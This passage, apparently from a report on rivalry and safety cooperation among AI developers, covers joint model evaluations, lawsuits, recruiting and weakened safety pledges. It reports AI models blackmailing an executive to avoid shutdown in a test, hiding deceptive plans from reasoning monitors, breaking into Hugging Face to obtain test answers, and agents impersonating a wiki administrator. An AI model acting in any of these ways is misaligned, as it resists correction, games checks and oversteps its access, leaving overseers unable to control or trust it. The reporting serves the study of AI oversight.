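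Neither company could make the comparison entirely fair. OpenAI's staff had found many of the conflicting instructions by attacking OpenAI's models and then replayed them to Claude, which probably favoured Claude. They had also developed almost all the scheming tests against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. Claude has no equivalent of the separate "developer" instructions that OpenAI's business customers can normally give a model, so OpenAI left them out, which put its own models at a disadvantage. With them, GPT-4.1's score on the tutor test rose above 0.75 and o3's above 0.98.

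A more serious limit was that both companies tested only models already on sale, so any findings came too late to affect the decision to release them. The companies also gave up less than "joint evaluation" suggests, since a competitor could already send prompts to these models as a paying customer. Each company's contribution was to loosen its safeguards for the tests and agree to publication. Testing unreleased models would show whether a company is willing to let a rival's findings delay a launch.

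Crouse reported that Anthropic was pleased with the precedent but expected closely coordinated testing to remain "a small part" of its safety evaluations. The effort involved may be one reason, since OpenAI wanted more standardisation before another round, although it had found the tests fairly easy to run. It thought independent and government evaluators could help with standardisation.

### Testing without an invitation

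Developers also test competitors' models without asking. In June 2025 Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. In one scenario, a model managing a company's email read messages showing that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs. The rate was 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

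The scenario was artificial and left the models few other options, so these figures do not predict how often a real assistant would blackmail anyone. But the study included models from Google, xAI and DeepSeek, which did not take part in the joint evaluation. Uninvited testing does not require trust between companies, so it is easier to extend to a hostile rival. However, the tester has to test the models with the same safeguards that ordinary customers get, and the rival has not promised to respond.

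Anthropic has also released some of its testing tools. Its *Alignment Science Blog* lists Petri, an open-source program that uses AI agents to create test environments for other models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built on Petri to make a more realistic tool that simulates a coding assistant at work inside an AI company. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute wanted to deal with models that recognise a test and change their behaviour.

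A government body has little to lose by using Anthropic's software, but a rival developer might be more reluctant to judge its own models with it, at least if customers would see the scores.

### A shared warning about models' reasoning

In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, about 40 researchers in all, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The group included Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the 2021 forecast, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, including DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. A chain of thought is the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. The researchers argued that people or other AI systems can read this text and catch a model that is planning to misbehave.

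They argue that on a sufficiently hard task, such a model has to use the text it writes as working memory, so some of its important reasoning will be visible. On easier tasks it may still write out its plans, but it doesn't have to.

Korbak and colleagues thought developers could easily lose this advantage. If a company trains a model to produce reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to hide its real plans. Training that rewards only correct results may gradually make the reasoning less readable. Companies may also build new kinds of models that reason without writing anything down. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked developers to measure how well they can monitor each model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release.

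The following month, OpenAI found in the joint evaluation that o3's reasoning was usually explicit about plans to lie. Opus 4's reasoning was harder to follow because it often avoided words associated with deception, even when the model went on to deceive. A monitoring system that works on one company's model may therefore miss the same conduct in another's.

Researchers at rival companies could agree on this warning because publishing it required no sacrifice from their employers. Following its advice could put a developer at a disadvantage. The developer might have to reject a cheaper or more capable model because its reasoning is harder to read, while competitors go ahead with theirs. The paper contains no commitment to do this, and the companies themselves did not sign it.

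Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that by September 2026, OpenAI's Astra model was writing out its reasoning less often than earlier models. Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher, considered this more serious than an incident in which an OpenAI model broke into the AI library Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. OpenAI denied that Astra's thinking had moved into a hidden layer and said it had not intended the change. Korbak and colleagues had warned that such a loss could happen without developers intending it.

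### Early access for defenders

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began offering trusted outsiders powerful models for defence against cyberattacks. By then, leading models could find previously unknown software flaws without human help. Anthropic's Mythos was the first to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of finding and exploiting such flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber give security practitioners the chance to find and repair flaws before attackers do, as Meserole told Congress.

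These programmes benefit people who never deal with either company, since many organisations run the same software. They also help the companies commercially, because the defenders are potential customers and a serious attack with one of their models could bring lawsuits or strict regulation. A security firm with early access learns what the model can do to software, but not necessarily how it behaves in tests for deception, and the firm may not have a say in when the developer releases the model to everyone else.

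### What companies keep to themselves

Companies share information most readily when the threat is an outsider, such as a criminal with a jailbreak, a spy or someone copying their models. A warning then helps a rival without giving it much of an advantage, and the company can expect warnings in return. Companies have more reason to withhold information about their own models, because a company that tells competitors its unreleased model can design a cyberattack also reveals roughly how far ahead it is.

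Secrecy about capabilities is sometimes defensible. In the 2013 race model, teams that learned each other's strength often took greater risks. Publishing the details of a dangerous ability can also help people who want to misuse it. For biological risks, the Forum has proposed sorting test results by whether they should be made public, shared only with trusted experts or kept private. These reasons for secrecy apply much less to findings about a company's own conduct, such as how long it tested a model or what went wrong during testing.

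Anthropic's safety team acknowledged in its half of the joint evaluation that much of the field's alignment testing happens inside companies, which publish it late or never. This can happen without any bad motive, because writing up an internal test for outsiders takes time that staff could spend on the next model.

Incidents are the hardest case for sharing. In one that became public in September 2026, OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. They also impersonated its administrator, using a username that replaced one letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic character. OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months without disclosing it (Moody, 2026, *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*). A warning could have helped other developers, who train similar agents. OpenAI may have warned them privately, since the Forum's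 agreement covers dangerous forms of autonomy, but it had no duty to.

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing that September could have stronger powers. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it is modeled on the stockbrokers' regulator FINRA. FINRA can demand records from its members and fine or expel those that break its rules.

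## 2023–2026: Lawsuits, poaching and public quarrels

While safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were testing each other's models, the two companies were fighting over customers, staff and government contracts. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competed with both, was suing OpenAI.

### Musk's case against OpenAI

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case, and sued again in federal court on 5 August. By November he was making 26 claims, xAI had joined as a plaintiff, and Microsoft was among the defendants. He mainly accused Altman and Brockman of taking his donations on the promise that OpenAI would put people before profit, and then building a huge business.

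In one claim, xAI alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had ordered OpenAI's investors to "fund no competitors". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found little evidence for this. She wrote in the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that xAI relied on newspaper articles and could not produce a statement from any investor. xAI had also raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors.

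Altman denied giving such an order. He said some investors had continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information, and would lose it if they made non-passive investments in a competitor. Even this milder rule could make a race worse, because it pushes investors to pick one company. An investor with large stakes in several developers loses less when one of them slows down, and so might be more willing to accept a slowdown. But OpenAI had an ordinary reason for the rule, since an investor could misuse its secrets to help a rival.

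In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, and OpenAI's board refused. The offer could hurt OpenAI even if rejected, because OpenAI was then working out how much its nonprofit should receive for giving up control, and a high bid made a low figure hard to defend. In its counterclaims that April, OpenAI (2025) called the offer "a sham bid" and part of a campaign to help Musk's own company "seize the technological lead". Reuters' *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025) reported in August that the judge had let the counterclaims go ahead, but she had not decided whether they were true.

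In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers found the evidence unclear but let a jury consider whether Musk's donations came with conditions. Musk said the conditions were that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. An economist working for Musk put the damages at $79 billion to $134 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft*, 2026). In April, before the trial, Musk asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's nonprofit. He also dropped his fraud claims, leaving two of the original 26 claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Fortune, 2026).

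### What the trial settled

Before opening statements on 28 April, Gonzalez Rogers asked both sides to control their "propensity to use social media to make things worse outside this courtroom", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Lectures Musk, Altman on Trading Social Media Barbs* (2026). She also ruled that AI's danger to human survival was outside the scope of the trial, so three weeks of testimony did little to establish whether OpenAI had become more careless as it became more commercial.

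Musk's cross-examiner asked him whether xAI had trained its chatbot, Grok, by distilling OpenAI's models. Musk called this a general practice among AI companies and, when pressed, answered "Partly". That same month, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were reportedly sharing information to stop Chinese companies from distilling their models. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. It had also delayed other models by requesting more information, according to testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said the company had not resisted.

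On 18 May the nine jurors decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). They also did not rule on OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its employees for a rival business (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). The verdict is therefore not evidence of whether OpenAI kept its founding promises.

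Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the ruling set a precedent "to loot charities" (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). Gonzalez Rogers suggested the appeal would be hard to win, since whether he had sued in time was a question of fact and the jury had plenty of evidence.

The rest of the case continued, and in July the judge appointed a mediator for Musk's antitrust claims and for any other claims and counterclaims without a final judgment (MLex, *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI*, 2026). In *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, Swift (2026) thought the trial had made the antitrust claims no easier to prove, because so many witnesses had described intense competition, which is evidence against a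 monopoly.

### xAI's own suits

xAI filed a separate suit against OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of poaching employees and stealing trade secrets. OpenAI's lawyers answered that it did not "need or want anyone's — much less xAI's — trade secrets", and that xAI was suing because it could not match OpenAI's innovation (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Musk’s xAI Filed Secrets Suit to ‘Bully’ Ex-Workers* (2025)).

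Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI revise it. She refused xAI's request for six months to investigate further, writing that it should have investigated before it sued (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI*, 2026). She dismissed the revised version on 15 June, ruling that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, to misappropriate xAI's secrets (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026). xAI appealed in July. OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay $1 million of its legal fees, days after Apple filed its own trade secret suit against OpenAI (Stanciuc, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, 2026).

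In August 2025 xAI and X, Musk's social network, sued OpenAI and Apple, which had built ChatGPT into its devices. The suit, filed in Texas, alleged that the two had conspired to monopolise the chatbot market. Apple settled in September 2026 on undisclosed terms, and a jury in Fort Worth is due to hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report.

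### Meta's recruiting campaign

Meta had fallen behind the leading developers by the spring of 2025. In June it agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began personally recruiting researchers from rivals. On 30 June he sent staff a list of 11 recruits, most from OpenAI, with others from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. Three researchers from OpenAI's Zurich office also joined.

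Most of the famous pay figures come from someone with a reason to exaggerate or play them down:

| Claim | Who made it | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Meta offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and more than that in yearly pay | Sam Altman, on a podcast | Wanted to keep his staff |
| Only a few very senior people could get offers on that scale | Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, to Meta employees | Had to manage colleagues who were paid less |
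| The three Zurich researchers did not get $100 million signing bonuses | Lucas Beyer, one of the three | Was talking about his own pay |
| Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, got about $250 million over four years | *The New York Times* | None, but it relied on people familiar with the talks |
| Andrew Tulloch of Thinking Machines Lab turned down as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years | *The Wall Street Journal* | None, but Meta called the description inaccurate |

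The first three claims can all be true, because a company can offer a few people enormous sums and pay everyone else much less. Most of the money was in shares that a recruit would receive over several years, so "signing bonus" was probably the wrong term.

Altman said in mid-June that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers. Within two weeks, several well-known researchers had, including Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told staff he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something", according to *Wired*. OpenAI reviewed its pay and gave many of its researchers and engineers special bonuses in August. Dario Amodei said Anthropic would not match individual offers, because it would be unfair to pay one person ten times as much as an equally good colleague just for being picked by Zuckerberg.

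*Wired* reported in August that at least three recruits had left Meta's new laboratory within two months of its launch, including two who returned to OpenAI after less than a month. Zhao reportedly threatened to go back too, and Meta made him the laboratory's chief scientist. Tulloch, who had first turned Meta down, joined in October. These cases can't be used to estimate a retention rate, because journalists are more likely to write about a researcher who quits than one who stays.

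SignalFire, a venture capital firm, had published broader figures in May 2025, just before the campaign. It estimated that Anthropic kept 80 percent of its recruits for two years, DeepMind 78 percent, OpenAI 67 percent and Meta 64 percent. Meta began the campaign with the lowest retention rate of the four, though large pay offers may have helped it hire people.

OpenAI also recruited aggressively. In January 2026 it rehired three former employees from Thinking Machines Lab, two of whom had co-founded that company. In 2015, OpenAI's founders had complained about DeepMind's counteroffers.

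### Cutting off a competitor's access

Windsurf made a programming tool that many customers used with Anthropic's Claude. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf's chief executive said he had less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July. Anthropic restored the access after another company, Cognition, bought Windsurf, which suggests the prospective owner had mattered more than the shortage.

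On 1 August *Wired* reported that Anthropic had also cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had been using its coding tools in breach of its terms, which bar customers from using Claude to build competing services. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard in the industry, and called the decision disappointing because its own models remained available to Anthropic.

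Anthropic said OpenAI would still have access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. On 27 August, 26 days after the *Wired* story, the two companies published their joint evaluation. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told TechCrunch that the cut-off was unrelated to the evaluation, and that he expected competition to remain fierce even while the safety teams worked together.

### Advertisements and election money

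In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. Anthropic responded in February with Super Bowl commercials in which chatbots interrupted personal conversations to sell things, and it promised that Claude would stay free of ads. Altman said the commercials were funny but "clearly dishonest", since OpenAI had said it would not run ads in that way. He also accused Anthropic of selling an expensive product to rich people. Later that month, at a summit in India, Altman and Amodei stood next to each other for a group photograph but did not join hands when everyone else on stage did.

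The companies' political disagreement matters more for racing. Leading the Future, a political group that wants light national rules in place of separate state laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who gave his own money. The group campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

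A law that applied to every developer could remove much of the reason to cut corners, because companies would no longer have to fear that being careful would put them behind their competitors. People at the two companies made such a law harder to pass by funding opposite sides of the debate over it. But Anthropic could hardly have avoided the quarrel without giving up on the law.

### The Pentagon dispute

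The Department of War wanted AI companies to permit "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might control.

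Altman had told his staff that OpenAI shared Anthropic's two limits. Hours after Trump's order, he announced that OpenAI had reached an agreement to supply models for classified work. He said the agreement respected those limits and the department should offer every company the same terms. He also opposed the designation. Critics thought the contract's wording depended too much on how the government interpreted the law. Within days, OpenAI added stronger language on surveillance, and Altman admitted the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

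Amodei reacted more angrily than he had in the advertising quarrel. In a message to staff that leaked in early March, he called OpenAI's account of the deal "straight up lies". He later apologised for the tone.

Employees of the rival companies were more supportive. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their employers to keep the same limits as Anthropic. They wrote that the department was relying on each company's fear that the others would give in, and that this could work only if nobody knew where the others stood. This is almost exactly an assurance game, which the signers tried to solve by making their own position public. When Anthropic sued over the designation in March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting it.

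The employers did not stay united. By May the department had agreements with eight AI companies and said that all of them had accepted "any lawful use", according to Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026). Anthropic was not among them. So OpenAI and the department describe the limits differently, and both have an interest in how the public sees them. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to say whether its safety committee reviewed the contract.

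Of these quarrels, this dispute came closest to testing joint restraint. A customer that can turn to another supplier has little reason to accept one company's conditions. If the other leading developers had also refused, the department would have had to negotiate or use weaker models. Anthropic lost contracts because it refused, and its rivals could gain that business.

### Do quarrels damage safety cooperation?

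If hostility between companies stopped their safety teams from working together, the joint work should have dried up during the worst quarrels. It did not:

| Month | Quarrel | Safety cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Court refuses Musk's request to block OpenAI's restructuring | Frontier Model Forum's members agree to share warnings |
| July 2025 | Meta is hiring from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Researchers at all four companies publish a warning about models' reasoning |
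| August 2025 | News breaks that Anthropic has cut off OpenAI | OpenAI and Anthropic publish their joint evaluation |
| February 2026 | Super Bowl commercials, election money, the Pentagon dispute | The Forum reports that members have exchanged jailbreaks and security flaws |

The August timing is weaker evidence of cooperation than it looks, because OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed on the evaluation and run most of the tests before the cut-off. Publication shows only that the quarrel was not bad enough to stop them from releasing finished work. Anthropic's promise to keep access open for safety tests is better evidence, because the company made it during the quarrel.

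The quarrels also had little effect on business when both sides stood to gain. In May 2026 SpaceX, which had merged with Musk's xAI, agreed to sell Anthropic all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Musk was in court against another rival at the time.

All this cooperation required only modest sacrifice and little trust. Slowing down together would require much more of both. An executive who thinks a competitor lies about its contracts will probably not believe what it says about its training runs unless outsiders can check.

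The longest feud also involved xAI, which stayed out of both the Forum and the joint evaluation. Musk's lawsuits may have made OpenAI reluctant to work with xAI, but xAI has also done little safety work with companies Musk wasn't suing, so the feud is probably not the main reason it stayed out.

### What researchers take with them

Staff who change employers could help with safety, because they know which methods worked at their old company and whom to call there. The best example is Jan Leike, who moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and then, in May 2024, to Anthropic. In February 2026, the day before Anthropic released its commercials, Altman announced that Dylan Scandinaro of Anthropic would become OpenAI's head of preparedness, leading its preparations for severe risks from its models.

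Leike left OpenAI in protest, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Someone who leaves for that reason brings the new employer useful knowledge and a low opinion of the old one. That opinion may well be accurate, in which case the mistrust is useful information, but mistrust still makes an agreement between the two companies harder to reach.

Meta's hiring campaign was less likely to improve safety. In his list of recruits, Zuckerberg mainly praised their work on particular models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini, and people with that experience bring knowledge that helps a company catch up. In the version of the 2013 race model where all teams know each other's strength, a smaller lead or more enmity between teams makes the leader less careful. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If hiring halves the lead, the chance rises to 80 percent,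 and if it also raises enmity to 1, the chance reaches 90 percent.

The model overstates how much a developer loses by coming second. It also treats precautions as equally burdensome in every case, but a good safety researcher might make them easier for the new employer. For someone like Leike or Scandinaro, that benefit could easily outweigh the harm of a slightly smaller lead. The same argument is much harder to make for a $250 million offer to someone who builds AI models, and companies that pay such sums need to earn the money back.

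Lawsuits over departing staff could fail to protect developers' secrets and still discourage researchers from sharing safety knowledge. Lin's rulings suggest that a company cannot win such a case merely by showing that an engineer took secrets and had an offer from a rival. But a researcher who has watched xAI sue may still decide it is safer not to discuss anything from an old job, including a safety test that the new employer should run.

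## 2025–2026: Shorter tests, and safety rules tied to what rivals do

In 2017, when the Asilomar principle warned against cutting corners on "safety standards", advanced AI had no such standards. By early 2025, most of the leading American developers had written their own in their safety frameworks. Outsiders could now compare a company's conduct with its rules, but a company in a hurry could also loosen those rules.

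### Less time for testers

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to check new models for serious risks, down from months. The newspaper had spoken to eight people who knew about the testing. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers had six months for that model and found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. Some testers had less than a week for o3.

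OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Days later it published a new version of its safety framework that relied more on automated tests to speed up product development, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that more in-depth reviews would supplement these tests.

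The reply is partly convincing. A program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, so a shorter test may cover as much as a longer one did. But automated tests mostly check for faults that somebody has already thought of, and they are likely to miss the kind of ability that took people two months to find in GPT-4. OpenAI was taking less care by the crude yardstick that Downs and colleagues suggested, which here is how long it tested its earlier model. However, Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's safety committee had delayed several models, which is evidence against that conclusion.

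Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's new framework also no longer required tests of whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy, making them a voluntary consideration instead. Automation does not explain that change. OpenAI said it would handle the risk through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic revised its next security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) describes the revision as minor. Eight days after the revision, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

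### Late reports and same-day launches

Three companies released models in 2025 without publishing a safety report at the same time:

| Model | Launch | Safety report | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March | About three weeks later | Google called the first release experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April | None | OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July | About six weeks later | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous abilities but had not published the results |

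A company that publishes a report late may have run its tests and only been slow to write them up. But the public was using the model before anyone outside the company could look for gaps in the testing. OpenAI's explanation is also weaker than it sounds, because GPT-4.1 was among the models that helped simulated users with bioweapons in the joint evaluation. A model can therefore need a report even when it is well short of the frontier.

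Anthropic and OpenAI also launched competing models on the same day in February 2026, as Cravath noted. Both models may simply have been ready, but a company that wants to match a rival's launch date is less likely to delay its own launch because of a worrying test result. Anthropic had promised a report on the risk of sabotage by each major new model, and it published the report for Claude Opus 4.6, its February model, five days after the launch.

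### The 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence collected up to 3 June. The table, drawn from the institute's summary, shows the overall grades from this edition and the previous one, and the July grades in two of the six areas.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
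|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F |

These grades are opinions, and the institute that commissioned them also organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause. A lower grade also doesn't necessarily mean that a company ran fewer tests. OpenAI's overall grade fell even though the institute said the company now led in risk assessment, because it used a broader set of tests and worked with outside testers.

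According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally", and some of them had cited conditions about competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built anything durable to replace it.

### Clauses about competitors

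OpenAI added its condition in April 2025, writing in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". Before doing so, OpenAI said it would rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) means more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI promises there to share information to support that claim.

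In February 2025, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This was looser than OpenAI's provision because it set no conditions like OpenAI's four.

Meta's February 2025 framework built the comparison with rivals into its danger threshold, which depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a rival had already released a model that could guide a novice through making a toxin, a Meta model with the same skill would enable nothing unique. Meta could then conclude that its model had not reached the threshold, without needing to invoke an exception.

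Anthropic had a clause of this kind in October 2024, before OpenAI did, and went much further in February 2026. The 2024 clause let the company lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act.

### What Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to stop developing and deploying if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. The policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining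 safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that promise with a list of measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do and a list of measures it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

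The lists differ most for AI that could dramatically speed up research. Under the industry list, a developer should make a strong argument that even a leading state could not use its models, or steal them, to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. In its own list, Anthropic mostly promises to do certain work, such as ambitious security research, logging all critical development activity and systematically testing its models' alignment, rather than to achieve particular results.

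Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others moved ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

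A duty to delay survives in an appendix about competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The last row of this table is not in the appendix but follows from it:

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What the appendix requires |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
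| Strong evidence that all who have one, or soon will, can make such an argument | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards match theirs |
| Strong evidence that one has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| At least one close rival is careless, or nobody can tell | No delay |

The old pledge counts as withdrawn because there is no public evidence that its condition was met. On 10 February, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it liked. It dropped the pledge two weeks later, when the pledge looked increasingly likely to constrain the company.

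### An honest offer or a way out

Tying a promise to what rivals do is not dishonest in itself. In an assurance game it can reassure them, depending on the details.

Promises to hold back dangerous models as long as rivals do can protect existing cooperation, but they can't start it. Suppose three developers each promise to hold back as long as both of the others do. If all three are already holding back, they are bound to continue. But all three can race indefinitely without breaking a promise if none of them is holding back to begin with.

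A small change in wording would fix this. Each developer could promise to hold back from 1 March if both of the others sign the same undertaking by 1 February. A rival could then meet the condition by signing, before giving anything up, and all three would start holding back together. The windfall clause that takes effect only when every competitor has signed works the same way. None of the four companies' clauses works like this, because they depend on what rivals have already done or can do.

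The condition also has to be public enough for a rival to try to meet it. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its "best judgment". A rival that wanted to trigger Anthropic's duty to delay would therefore not know how much proof to offer, or to whom.

Verification is the harder requirement. In the first section's assurance game, a company does better by taking care once it thinks its rival is more than one third likely to do the same. Anthropic asks for strong evidence about all its close competitors. If that means being 90 percent sure of all four rivals together, and the four act independently, it has to be about 97 percent sure of each. A company that was only 60 percent sure of its rival would still do better in the game by taking care, but the appendix would not require Anthropic to do so at that level of confidence.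 Outside inspectors with good access to every company could supply much of the missing evidence.

When evidence about rivals is missing, as it usually is, OpenAI's requirements stay in force but Anthropic is free to continue. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has released something dangerous, while Anthropic has to delay only if it has evidence that its rivals are far behind or careful. OpenAI's clause is better on this point, although OpenAI, like Anthropic, decides for itself whether its condition has been met.

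Both companies also consider marginal risk, the danger one company adds to what others have already created. This can mislead when several companies do it at once. If a careless developer creates a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and four others each add 2 points by loosening their safeguards, each of the four can call its own contribution small, but together they raise the risk to about 18 percent. Anthropic's policy offers some protection: if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company must publish an analysis of its competitors and describe its efforts to get governments to act. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

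Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's panel, said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His description is harsher than anything in the clauses, but Anthropic's policy allows it to go ahead with a model that it considers a significant risk in absolute terms if it judges that the benefits justify the risk.

### Has anyone used the clauses?

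There is no public sign that OpenAI has invoked its clause, which is reasonable evidence that it has not, because it promised to announce any adjustment. The lack of an announcement is much weaker evidence about Google DeepMind or Meta. Meta in particular could decide that a model was not uniquely dangerous because of a rival's model, and outsiders might never learn that this was the reason.

Anthropic's appendix was nearly tested in November 2026. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November, in a filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this. Both statements can be true because the policy lets Anthropic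 count a doubling in the pace of progress that it expects but has not observed.

The appendix also applies to a highly capable model that Anthropic will "imminently develop", so the appendix's first condition may well have been met. But the filing did not identify the models Anthropic meant or give dates for them, and the company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

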